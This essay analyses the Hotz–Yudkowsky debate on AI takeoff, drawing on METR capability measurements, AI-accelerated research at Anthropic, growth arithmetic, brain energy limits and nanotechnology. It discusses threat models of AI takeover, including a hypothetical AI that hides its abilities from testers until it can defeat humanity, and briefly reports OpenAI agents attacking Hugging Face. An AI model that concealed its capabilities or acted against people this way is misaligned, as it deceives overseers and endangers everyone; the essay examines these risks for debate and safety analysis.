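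On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse where no computer could check the answer. When asked to design new tests for AI systems, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI that improves AI without help would have to choose what to work on, so these weaknesses are directly relevant to takeoff.

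Two outsiders have checked the statistics behind the chart. METR assumes that each tenfold increase in the time people need makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption and recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This means some of the early progress on the chart was less impressive than it looked, and the gains since then have been harder to make.

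METR's time horizons are based on how long each task takes people, and METR treated these times as exact even for tasks that few people had attempted or nobody had finished. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in these times could move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling times by less than 10 per cent. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that remains untested.

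The writer Ramez Naam thinks the chart is misleading for a different reason. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares it with what AI does for researchers inside companies. He finds that AI can handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible assignments. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times longer. Part of the difference may arise because METR bases its human times on generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times faster.

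The 41-fold gap alone would delay things by less than two years, since it amounts to between five and six doublings at four months each. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because horizons inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters had expected.

OpenAI's own figures look different at a lower success rate. Its *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks its agents completed rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The October agents therefore did better on the four-to-eight-hour tasks than the March agents had done on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete 23 per cent of the time more than doubled in seven months.

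A researcher who checks every result can benefit from an agent that often fails, but an AI working unsupervised on its successor needs to be much more reliable. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that work that looked finished could also contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. By late 2026, AI was a valuable assistant but still some way from replacing the people who build it.

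### The foom dispute

Yudkowsky had been arguing about AI takeoff for fifteen years when he debated Hotz. The blogger Scott Alexander recounts this history in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson expected AI to transform the world over decades or longer, with each invention leading to the next, as in the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky expected this transformation to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on the starting point.

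Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later made the case for gradual change precise by predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that anyone who can build an impressive machine could have built a slightly worse but still useful one a little earlier. He therefore expected an AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before one that is great at it.

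Yudkowsky answered that some inventions, such as the nuclear bomb, have no useful weaker version. He also pointed out that the number of neurons in the brain roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, with no dramatic result, and quadrupled again between chimpanzees and humans, who went on to invent mathematics and spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so it had left easy improvements untouched, whereas AI companies are always looking for such improvements. This is a good reply, and it persuaded Alexander not to put much weight on the chimpanzee comparison.

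Yudkowsky's argument about who does the research is stronger, and it applies directly to Hotz. For decades, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every year and a half. Yudkowsky pointed out that this pace depends on how much thinking the engineers do and is not a law of nature. If minds that ran a million times faster took over the work, they would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. The next doubling would take them about 47 seconds if thinking were all that mattered. In practice they would have to wait for factories and experiments, but it would be strange if each doubling still took a year and a half.

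Hotz's arithmetic keeps the doubling time fixed at four years, although he accepted that AIs would eventually be better than people at designing AIs. He would need a reason to think that better designers would make little difference to the doubling time. One plausible reason is that chip factories and power stations take time to build, but this limits hardware more than software.

### An economy that doubles every two years

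Hotz also predicted in his post that machines would speed up economic growth. World output grows by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. He wrote that machines reproduce about ten times as fast as people, so the economy will come to double every two years as they gradually take over the world's work. He found that rate approachable and thought it sounded awesome, though he thought doubling every day would be scary.

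Hotz reached two years by mixing up two comparisons. He got his factor of ten by comparing the machines' doubling time of four years with the human population's fastest doubling time, which was 35 years in the 1960s. He then applied that factor to the economy's doubling time of 23 years. But if machines double every four years, an economy made up of machines should also double about every four years, unless each machine also becomes more productive.

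An economy that doubles every two years grows 41 per cent a year. It would be 32 times its original size after ten years and about 1,000 times after twenty. Christiano, the leading defender of gradual change, expected output to double over eight years before it first doubled in two, so even in his view the two-year doublings Hotz was comfortable with would come well into the takeoff. Hotz and Christiano both called this slow, but it would remake the world within a working life.

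The handover might also seem sudden. Suppose machines produce 1 per cent of the world's output, and that their output doubles every two years while the rest doubles every 23. Total growth starts at 3.4 per cent a year, which is close to normal. It reaches about 6 per cent after seven years and over 20 per cent after fifteen. Someone watching only the total would have little warning for the first several years, though they could have predicted the rise by tracking the machines' output separately.

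Yudkowsky doubted that the economy would give much warning. He said, apparently in earnest, that AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car, because governments can delay car sales but a dangerous AI doesn't need their approval. In late 2026, world output was far from doubling in four years. This suggests that a one-year doubling was still some way off if Christiano was right, but it is little evidence of how close superintelligence was if Yudkowsky was right.

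### AI that speeds up AI research

By 2026, researchers had evidence from inside an AI company as well as analogies with factories and chimpanzees. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studying how much the company's AI was speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

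The estimate comes partly from an index that combines models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the speed-up. It attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

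Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of how much AI helped them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because they came from informal polls that people answered with little thought. Even if the answers were accurate, a company whose staff write code 12 times as fast doesn't develop models 12 times as fast, because they still have to wait for experiments to finish and decide what to try next.

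There are also reasons to doubt the doubling itself. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI is strongest, and Infobae notes METR's warning that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano could explain much of the acceleration by faster growth in spending and other inputs. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

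If METR is right, Christiano's prediction about mediocre self-improvement has come true, since AI was speeding up AI research well before it could do the research alone. But we can't tell from the doubled pace how long the mediocre stage will last. If two years of progress at the old pace now take one year, ten years of progress at the old pace would take five years if the speedup stayed constant, and less if it grew.

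- If the pace stays at twice the old one, it takes five years.
- If every two old years of progress raise the pace by one more step, from 2 times to 3, then 4 and so on, it takes about 2.9 years.
- If every two old years of progress double the pace again, it takes about 1.9 years, and after two years the curve reaches infinity.

The last is a hyperbolic curve. Neither man expected progress to follow one strictly, though Yudkowsky thought it might come close. These futures all start from the same measurement but differ in how much each improvement helps with the next. Research may also get harder as the easy discoveries run out, which would slow progress in all of them. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

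### Forecasts at the end of 2026

In November 2026, several well-known forecasters expected events to move much faster than Hotz had. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over its own development. He wrote that it seemed the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all". Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. OpenAI was aiming to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

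Christiano, now on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" of a world in which, within six months, a disaster killed very large numbers of people or somebody overthrew the government. This is compatible with his earlier defense of gradual change, which was about takeoff, because a gradual takeoff can begin early. He had also always allowed about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, and a disaster on that scale wouldn't necessarily require superintelligence.

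These warnings come from a small group of people, many of whom know one another and rely on the same few measurements. Mother Jones reports that even most of them thought the extreme risks were a few years away, not a few months. Naam's figures from real workplaces suggest later dates. In extrapolating, Todd also assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work AI has already taken over, and METR's tests of judgment give reason to doubt this.

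Some forecasters had recently been too cautious, however. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He was surprised that anyone had been surprised by it. Specialists' failure to forecast one year of progress at one company supports Yudkowsky's view of timing. It also makes Hotz's word "predictable" hard to defend, whether or not "slow" is right.

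### Whether more time would help

Late arrival and slow takeoff would both give people time to solve alignment, but under different conditions. If superintelligence is forty years away, researchers can study only weak systems for most of that time. A ten-year takeoff would give them a decade with AIs about as capable as themselves, while companies and governments compete to use those AIs.

The second kind of time is probably more useful. Alexander explains that in a slow takeoff, people could test AIs slightly below human level, see what goes wrong and persuade governments to act. In a fast one, they would need a complete solution in advance, with no chance to try it on anything similar. But a fast takeoff would leave one developer in charge who, if careful, could act without waiting for everyone else to agree.

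Yudkowsky objects that tests on weaker AIs may give the wrong answer. Suppose an AI has an IQ of 200, doubles it every six months, and expects to need 800 to build a weapon that could defeat humanity. It has a good reason to behave well and hide its abilities for a year. Progress would look safe and rather slow to its testers until the year was over. The deception works only if the AI can already plan it and no earlier AI was caught trying something similar. A slower takeoff gives people more chances to catch such an attempt.

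People also have to use the time to work on safety. At OpenAI, the working weeks researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, with faster growth after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. This large increase in effort doesn't show how much closer anyone came to a solution.

Hotz also wanted a date so that people could shut AI down in time. By late 2026, AI companies were publishing far more about their pace than they had in 2023, but people who read the figures still disagreed about whether to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, did not. Knowing more about the timing helped people understand the decision, but it did not produce the agreement a shutdown would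 need.

### How long a takeover would take

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, expects AIs that have gone through a feedback loop of self-improvement to quickly develop new weapons and then "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Hotz pictured AIs mining the solar system and turning to people only after they had used up the matter that was easier to get. He guessed that this would take about 1,000 years, according to the summary on LessWrong.

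The viewer who wrote that summary tried to check the guess. He said people use 1.1 × 10^15 kilograms of material today. From that figure, he calculated how long robots would take to use up the Moon, Mars, Mercury, Jupiter's moons and the asteroid belt, which together weigh 1.44 × 10^24 kilograms. Assuming a doubling every five years, he got 649 years.

His inputs give about 150 years, not 649. The second mass is about 1.3 billion times the first, which is roughly 30 doublings at five years each. Reaching 649 years would require a doubling time of about 21 years, so he may have used the growth rate of today's economy by mistake. With Hotz's doubling time of two years, the machines would finish in about 60 years. For the process to take 1,000 years, the robots would have to double only every 33 years, more slowly than the human economy does now.

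Including Jupiter, Hotz's favourite target, hardly changes this. Jupiter weighs about 1,300 times as much as everything on the viewer's list, but using it up would take only ten more doublings, or twenty years at his rate of one every two years. The starting point matters more. If the robots began with a millionth of what people use today, they would need another 20 doublings, which would add 40 years if each took two years and 100 years if each took five.

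When Hotz told Patel that this was a problem for future generations, Yudkowsky answered that exponential growth doesn't work like that. With a doubling every five years, 97 per cent of the list would still be untouched 25 years before the end, and half would remain five years before it. A generation that saw the machines working on only a small part of Mars might think it had centuries left.

Sixty years is an estimate of when the machines would run out of other things to use, but they could overpower people sooner. Robots that had used up a thousandth of the Moon would control about 67,000 times as much material as humanity does today. Starting from humanity's present level, they would get there in 16 doublings, or 32 years at Hotz's rate. If they grew on Earth first, or persuaded people to let them run existing factories, they might not need to build most of the machines.

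## What physics and search difficulty rule out

In the second half of the debate, Hotz argued that intelligence has hard limits. He thought evolution had already made the brain nearly as efficient as physics allows, which would leave machines little room to do better. He also thought that even a superintelligence could not solve some search problems on the first attempt, and his main example was designing diamond nanobots.

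### The least energy a computer can use

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy a computer needs to erase a bit, which means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. The information about the bit's earlier value can't be destroyed, so it passes into the surroundings as extra disorder among the molecules, that is, as heat.

Two equally likely states have an entropy of *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin). Multiplying by the temperature *T* gives the least heat that erasing one bit can release:

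E = *kT* ln 2

At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, erasing one bit takes at least 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 joules, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it could perform at most about 6.7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

The limit concerns efficiency, not speed, and a slow computer can still be efficient. One viewer nonetheless awarded this point to Yudkowsky because nerve signals travel at roughly the speed of sound, far more slowly than signals in a wire.

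### How far the brain is from the limit

Nobody knows how much computing the brain does. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He judged that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and found anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible. The range comes from multiplying the about 10^13 to 10^15 signals that cross the brain's synapses each second by the 1 to 100 operations a computer might need to imitate each one.

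As a rough check, Carlsmith took a program that recognizes objects in photographs about as well as people do, guessed what share of the brain does the same job, and scaled up the program's computation to the whole brain. His middle guess was between 10^15 and 10^16 operations per second. He didn't trust this method much, and compared it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

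How far the brain is from the limit also depends on how many bits each operation erases. An entry of 1,000 in the table means the brain uses 1,000 times the energy the limit requires. The first three rows follow from Carlsmith's figures. The last comes from Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency*, which argues that the brain is close to the practical limits for a computer of its kind.

| Erasures per operation | 10^15 operations a second | 10^16 | 10^17 |
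|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the ideal) | 7 million | 700,000 | 70,000 |
| 8 (simple 8-bit arithmetic) | 800,000 | 80,000 | 8,000 |
| 670 (digital circuits of about 2020) | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 320,000 (noisy analogue signals) | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |

The 0.2 means that a brain with such costly operations could not do 10^17 of them a second on 20 watts.

Yudkowsky said in the debate that the brain was about a million times less energy-efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* quotes an earlier passage in which Yudkowsky put the figure at half a million. His reason was that the brain must pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre before that stretch can fire again. Half a million is about right if the brain performs 10^16 operations a second that each erase one bit, or 10^15 that each erase 13.

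A LessWrong commenter also started from 10^16 operations a second but put the gap at four orders of magnitude. That estimate requires each operation to erase about 67 bits, though the commenter did not give a figure. The commenter understood Hotz to be claiming a gap of only one order of magnitude. Hotz's total for humanity implies about 2 × 10^16 operations a second per brain, so a gap of one order would require each operation to erase about 34,000 bits.

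Dividing the limit among the synapses makes Hotz's claim look unlikely. The brain has roughly 2 × 10^14 synapses, and Cannell estimates that each handles a signal about once every two seconds. A brain at the Landauer limit could erase 67 million bits per signal, and it is hard to see why a synapse would need to erase so many.

Physicists Carlsmith interviewed reached similar conclusions. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, Riedel says it is very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the limit, and points out that living things sometimes use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. In another Open Philanthropy interview, Jared Kaplan calls the limit a reasonable loose ceiling and says he thinks the brain computes many orders of magnitude less.

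### The case for an efficient brain

Cannell agrees that the simplest form of the Landauer limit is far below the energy the brain uses, but he thinks it leaves out energy requirements that apply to any practical computer. His critics dispute three of these requirements.

According to *Brain Efficiency*, a reliable switch needs about 1 electronvolt. A switch that uses only about 0.02 electronvolts, roughly the Landauer minimum, will go wrong 49 per cent of the time, and at 0.1 electronvolts the error rate is still 1 per cent. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that a computer can recover most of the energy that holds a bit in place, so only the Landauer minimum has to become heat, however reliable the switch is.

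The second demand for energy comes from analogue signals. A synapse passes on a signal of varying strength, and it needs a great many ions to do this accurately because each ion is subject to random noise. Cannell estimates that an analogue multiplication with 8-bit accuracy uses about 6,000 electronvolts. By the reply's calculation, a digital multiplication could use less than 0.32 electronvolts, and no physical law requires multiplication to be analogue.

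Cannell also counts the energy that signals lose in wires, which make up most of the volume of both brains and chips. But moving a bit does not erase it. The reply gives the example of a full hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy.

Cannell answered that ordinary chips and brains do lose all this energy. He said he had meant only conventional computers, but conceded that he had sometimes forgotten to include the word "conventional". Machines that avoid the losses, by reversing their own steps or using superconducting wires, may never be practical.

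Hotz's claim needs the same qualification. If each of his 2 × 10^16 operations per second used as much energy as Cannell's analogue multiplication, the brain would need 19 watts, almost exactly its power budget. So the brain could be "pretty close" to the best efficiency possible with noisy analogue parts, but it is nowhere near the Landauer limit, the limit Hotz named.

Hotz also argued that evolution made the brain its present size because a bigger one would have used too much energy for our ancestors. Some evidence suggests that evolution pushed parts of the brain to their limits. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that axons, the long fibres that carry nerve signals, may be about as small as they can be. But evolution worked under constraints that mostly don't apply to an engineer with a power station. It had to build the brain out of cells, fit it inside a skull,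 and power it with food. Carlsmith lists constraints like these, along with slow, unreliable parts and no chance to start the design again.

### What this implies for AI

Cannell thinks the brain's efficiency matters for takeoff. If practical hardware could become a million times more efficient than the brain, an AI that reached human level would still have that much room to improve. That is perhaps two decades of progress at the usual rate, but the AI might make it much faster. If the brain is already near the practical limit, the first human-level AI will have little room left to improve.

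A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* doubted that takeoff depends on room to make hardware more efficient and put more weight on algorithms. Even perfectly efficient hardware can run a wasteful program. Another commenter gave the example of a student's clumsy first neural network. A chip might run it using as little energy as possible per calculation, but a better network could do the same job with a fraction of the calculations.

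A data centre also isn't limited to the 20 watts a human brain uses. Suppose an AI needs 10,000 times as much power as a brain for the same thinking. It would draw 200 kilowatts, and at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour its electricity would cost $14 an hour. A 100-megawatt data centre could run 500 of them. Companies would have to build the chips first, as Cannell pointed out when a critic said people could just make more, but that is a manufacturing limit rather than a physical one.

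Cannell's own figures also imply that machines could think much faster than people. He calculates that a machine as efficient as the brain, but a thousand times faster, would draw about 10 kilowatts and run about as hot as existing graphics chips. Nobody had built such a machine, but it would do almost three years of human thinking in a day. A machine a million times faster than the brain would need about 10 megawatts in a space the size of a skull and would be hotter than the surface of the Sun.

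An efficient brain could mean that human-level AI is closer. Cannell argues that if the brain is near its practical limit, it cannot compute much more than a modern graphics chip, so developers may already have enough hardware for a human-level mind. If Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 operations per second is right, the brain does a twentieth of the computing Hotz assumed, and machines need about 12 more doublings, instead of 16, to match all human brains combined.

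Physics does not rule out boiling the oceans, which Hotz also called impossible for a mind to do. The oceans have a mass of about 1.4 × 10^21 kilograms, and turning them to steam would take roughly 3.7 × 10^27 joules, which the Sun gives off in ten seconds. Hotz expected AIs to build a Dyson sphere, which would capture that output. An AI without one would need another source of energy.

### Codes and nanobots

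The day after the debate, Hotz wrote that people accept that a superintelligence won't crack AES keys, and should also accept that other searches, "like one-shotting diamond nanobots", are "still very hard" for it. AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, is a cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic by scrambling messages with a secret key. Its strongest version has 2^256 possible keys, about 10^77.

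The Landauer limit makes it hopeless to try every 256-bit key. If a computer at body temperature erased just one bit for each key, it would need about 3 × 10^56 joules, roughly what three trillion Suns would give off in their lifetimes. A quantum computer would need only about 2^128 steps, but that is still far too many to be practical.

But a large number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a search hard. Proteins are chains of smaller molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. A chain of 100 amino acids has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 10^130, far more than the number of AES keys. Biologists have still designed many new proteins that work.

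They can do this because similar sequences usually fold into similar shapes, and a protein that does its job badly can be a useful step towards one that does it well. The designers of AES deliberately removed clues like these. A key with one wrong bit turns the scrambled message into nonsense, just as a completely wrong key does, so an attacker cannot tell when a guess is close.

Hotz's nanobots would be made of a diamond-like material. Yudkowsky has elsewhere pointed to *Nanosystems*, a 1992 book in which the engineer Eric Drexler calculates how such machines might work and argues that physics permits them. Nobody had built one by the time of the debate. An engineer searching for a design would probably find some clues along the way, since a gear that nearly fits can lead to one that does. Hotz could still be right that finding a design in one attempt is too hard, but the difficulty of breaking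 AES is poor evidence for that.

In the debate, neither man said how hard the problem was. According to Mowshowitz's notes, when Yudkowsky pressed Hotz for a reason, Hotz said only that it couldn't be done.

### What AlphaFold shows

Hotz and Yudkowsky had a better example in AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Hotz pointed out that AlphaFold had learned from past data instead of reasoning from first principles, and said nobody could solve quantum theory that way. Yudkowsky replied that an AI would not need to solve quantum theory to kill people. When Hotz returned to the subject later, Yudkowsky noted that AlphaFold had needed only past data and no new experiments.

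Yudkowsky and Hotz were both right about AlphaFold. DeepMind trained it on protein structures that biologists had spent about fifty years working out in laboratories. It found patterns in them that people had missed, so a superintelligence might likewise learn much more from existing experiments than people have. But no comparable archive exists for diamond machines. To build them, an AI would have to calculate their behaviour from physics or do new experiments.

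By 2025 researchers were using AI to design proteins as well as to predict their shapes. BindCraft, a program by Martin Pacesa, Bruno Correia and colleagues, uses AlphaFold's network to design new proteins that stick to a chosen target. Between 10 and 100 per cent of its designs worked, depending on the target, without the mass screening that such projects had often needed. Pacesa and his colleagues call this "one-shot design" in the title of their paper.

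Enzymes are harder to design because they have to drive a chemical reaction, often in several steps. In the same year, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington used AI to design enzymes for a multi-step reaction and found working ones by testing fairly small batches. The researchers still had to make the proteins, measure their activity, and use X-rays to check that they had folded as planned.

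These results weaken Hotz's argument, since AI can now find good answers among an enormous number of possibilities with little trial and error. They are much weaker evidence that an AI could design a whole machine in one attempt. Suppose a machine has 100 parts that must all work, and each new design has a 90 per cent chance of working. The whole machine then has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of working. For the machine to have a 90 per cent chance, each part would need a 99.9 per cent chance.

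An AI could make nanobots far easier to build by testing their parts separately and fixing the ones that failed. But this would take time and equipment, and each experiment might give people a chance to notice. Hotz's point is therefore more convincing as an argument that an AI could not build nanobots suddenly and in secret than as an argument that it could never build them.

### Bacteria

Yudkowsky's simplest evidence for nanotechnology was that living things already have it. When Hotz called self-replication a pipe dream, Yudkowsky answered "bacteria", according to Mowshowitz's notes. Hotz asked whether AIs would use biology instead of silicon. Yudkowsky said they obviously wouldn't stick with silicon, and Hotz objected that this was not the usual story about foom.

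Bacteria prove that a microscopic machine can copy itself using ordinary materials. In good conditions, *E. coli* can divide about every 20 minutes. If one cell kept that up for a day, it would have 2^72 descendants, which would weigh several thousand tonnes. Real bacteria run out of food long before then, and an artificial replicator would also need energy and raw materials.

But evolution took a very long time and countless failures to produce bacteria. Bacteria show that self-replicating machines are possible, not that anybody could design a new kind without many failures. An AI might avoid some of the design work by modifying existing organisms, though it would then have to accept many of their weaknesses. Cannell, who was sceptical of Drexler's machines, thought a hostile AI would be more likely to use biotechnology.

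Yudkowsky's case does not depend on nanobots, and he told Hotz that talking about them might lose part of the audience. An AI that could not build nanobots might still use factories and robots to outcompete people, as in Hotz's own picture of machines taking over the solar system. It would probably take longer and be easier to notice.

### Killing literally everyone

Hotz also said that killing every person is hard. He pointed out that Covid had not done so, and said it would be hard to do with a biological weapon too. Yudkowsky preferred not to discuss how anybody might kill everyone, but agreed that wiping out every human this way would be difficult. Hotz concluded that people had been through worse and would be fine.

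That conclusion doesn't follow. If a disaster killed 99 per cent of eight billion people, the 80 million survivors would keep humanity from extinction, but few people would call that fine. The survivors also couldn't stop an AI that was still running. Yudkowsky asked whether humanity had ever fended off waves of alien invasions, and Hotz protested that this wasn't fair. But unlike a natural pandemic, an intelligent enemy can plan and look for the people it missed, so having survived pandemics is little evidence that people would survive such an enemy.

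## Who had to prove what

Hotz concluded that people would be fine because killing every one of them is hard. Mowshowitz thought Hotz argued this way throughout the debate, as if refuting any one step in Yudkowsky's account would show that people were safe. Yudkowsky explicitly denied that refuting foom, an AI's rapid self-improvement, would show this. But neither man asked who had to prove what, or how sure they had to be.

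Hotz began by putting the burden of proof on Yudkowsky. He said it was an extraordinary claim that an intelligence could explode inside a server farm and kill everyone with diamond nanobots, and he asked for extraordinary evidence. The astronomer Carl Sagan made this rule famous, and it can be stated precisely using probability theory. Someone who gives a claim one chance in 1,000 needs evidence that is 999 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false to reach even odds. Evidence that is equally likely either way should not change their estimate.

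Yudkowsky replied that his argument required only a large enough gap in ability between AI and humans, however slowly it opened. This is a much weaker claim than the one Hotz had attacked. Everyone dying by some means is at least as likely as everyone dying from nanobots after an intelligence explosion in a server farm, so it takes less evidence to establish. Yudkowsky still had to show that the gap would open and that the machines would use it against people.

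Whether a claim is extraordinary also depends on what you compare it with. Hotz's post compares thinking machines to "muscle machines", whose rise was slow and predictable. By that standard, a sudden explosion in intelligence would be very strange. Yudkowsky could answer that minds far more capable than people have never existed, so people staying in charge of them would be at least as strange.

*Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, supports Hotz only in his case against an intelligence explosion, or "foom". Thorstad argues that the growth foom requires is scientifically implausible, partly because good ideas get harder to find and one slow step can hold up a whole process.

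### Likely, possible or safe

People who argue about AI risk may be trying to prove any of these claims:

- AI will probably kill everyone.
- AI might kill everyone, and the chance is high enough to act on.
- Building more capable AI is safe.

Yudkowsky accepted the burden of showing that doom is likely. Hotz predicted that people would be fine but did not accept the burden of showing that building AI is safe. In *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a viewer complained that Hotz seemed to go from "it's possible for things to turn out ok" to "they definitely will". The viewer also thought that much of Hotz's case assumed, without support, that AIs would be like people and would keep the economy going.

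Neither man spent much time on whether the chance was high enough to act on, although this is the easiest of the three to show. Suppose that delaying AI would lead to 10 million deaths because new medicines would arrive later, and that extinction would kill 8 billion people. The delay would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. Even a much larger risk would not justify the delay if the delay did little to reduce it.

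Taken too far, this reasoning would let anyone demand almost any sacrifice by describing a large enough disaster, a problem that Yudkowsky himself named "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. So an argument for precaution still needs evidence that the danger is real and that the precaution would help. Hotz thought politicians would also be right to want a date before acting.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's notes thought the format put the burden of proof on the wrong side, given what would happen if Yudkowsky was right. He called it ridiculous to ask exactly what a superintelligence would do and then conclude that AI is safe if any part of the answer sounds implausible. He compared Yudkowsky's task to explaining general relativity to people who have never heard of it while an opponent keeps interrupting with quibbles. He advised making a shorter case, mentioning what experts think, and leaving the opponent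 to raise the technical details.

The commenter is right about the demand for details, but the burden of proof came partly from the question. The debate was about whether AI is likely to wipe out humanity, so Yudkowsky, who thought it was, had to explain why. If Patel had asked whether companies should build superintelligence, Hotz would have had to defend building it.

### Chains and routes

Hotz treated Yudkowsky's argument as a series of steps that must all happen for doom to occur. If there were five steps, for example, and each had an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of doom would be 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. If any step turned out to be impossible, the chance would fall to zero.

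The calculation assumes that every step is necessary and that each 80 per cent is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. People often forget the second condition. If they judge each step separately, the true chance of all five could be anything from zero to 80 per cent. It would be 80 per cent if the same hidden fact decided every step, so that either all five happened or none did.

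Yudkowsky calls one common version of this mistake the multiple stage fallacy. In his example, the forecaster Nate Silver estimated in August 2015 that Donald Trump had about a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him an even chance at each. But anybody who had watched Trump survive five stages would have learned that they had underestimated him and given him much better odds at the sixth. Yudkowsky adds that people are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100 per cent, and that they leave out other ways the event could happen.

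One surprising result doesn't prove that Silver's method was bad, since events with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen. People also make the opposite mistake, finding a detailed story more convincing because of details that make it less likely. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct if the numbers are right, and it shows where people disagree. In a 2021 report, Carlsmith, who had earlier estimated the brain's computing power, divided the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and got about 5 per cent. He later raised this to more than 10 per cent. Among reviewers who put their own numbers on the same steps, Thorstad got less than one in a million and Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, got more than 75 per cent.

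Now suppose there are three routes to doom, any one of which would be enough. An AI might kill people with a new weapon, machines might gradually take all the land and energy, or people might die in a war between AIs. If each route has an independent 30 per cent chance, the chance of escaping all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34 per cent, so the chance of doom is 66 per cent. Ruling out the weapon would only reduce it to 51 per cent.

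This calculation depends heavily on the routes being independent. The chance of doom could be as low as 30 per cent if they would all happen in the same circumstances, and would be 90 per cent if no two of them could happen together.

Yudkowsky's case requires that AIs become far more capable than people and that they not care whether people survive. If both conditions are met, he thinks, AIs could get rid of people in many ways. For example, if there is a 50 per cent chance that both are met, and three possible ways would then give a combined 66 per cent chance of doom, the overall chance is 33 per cent. An objection to nanobots affects only one of those ways, but a good argument that the gap in capability between AIs and people will stay small, or that engineers can make AIs care about people, would undermine all three.

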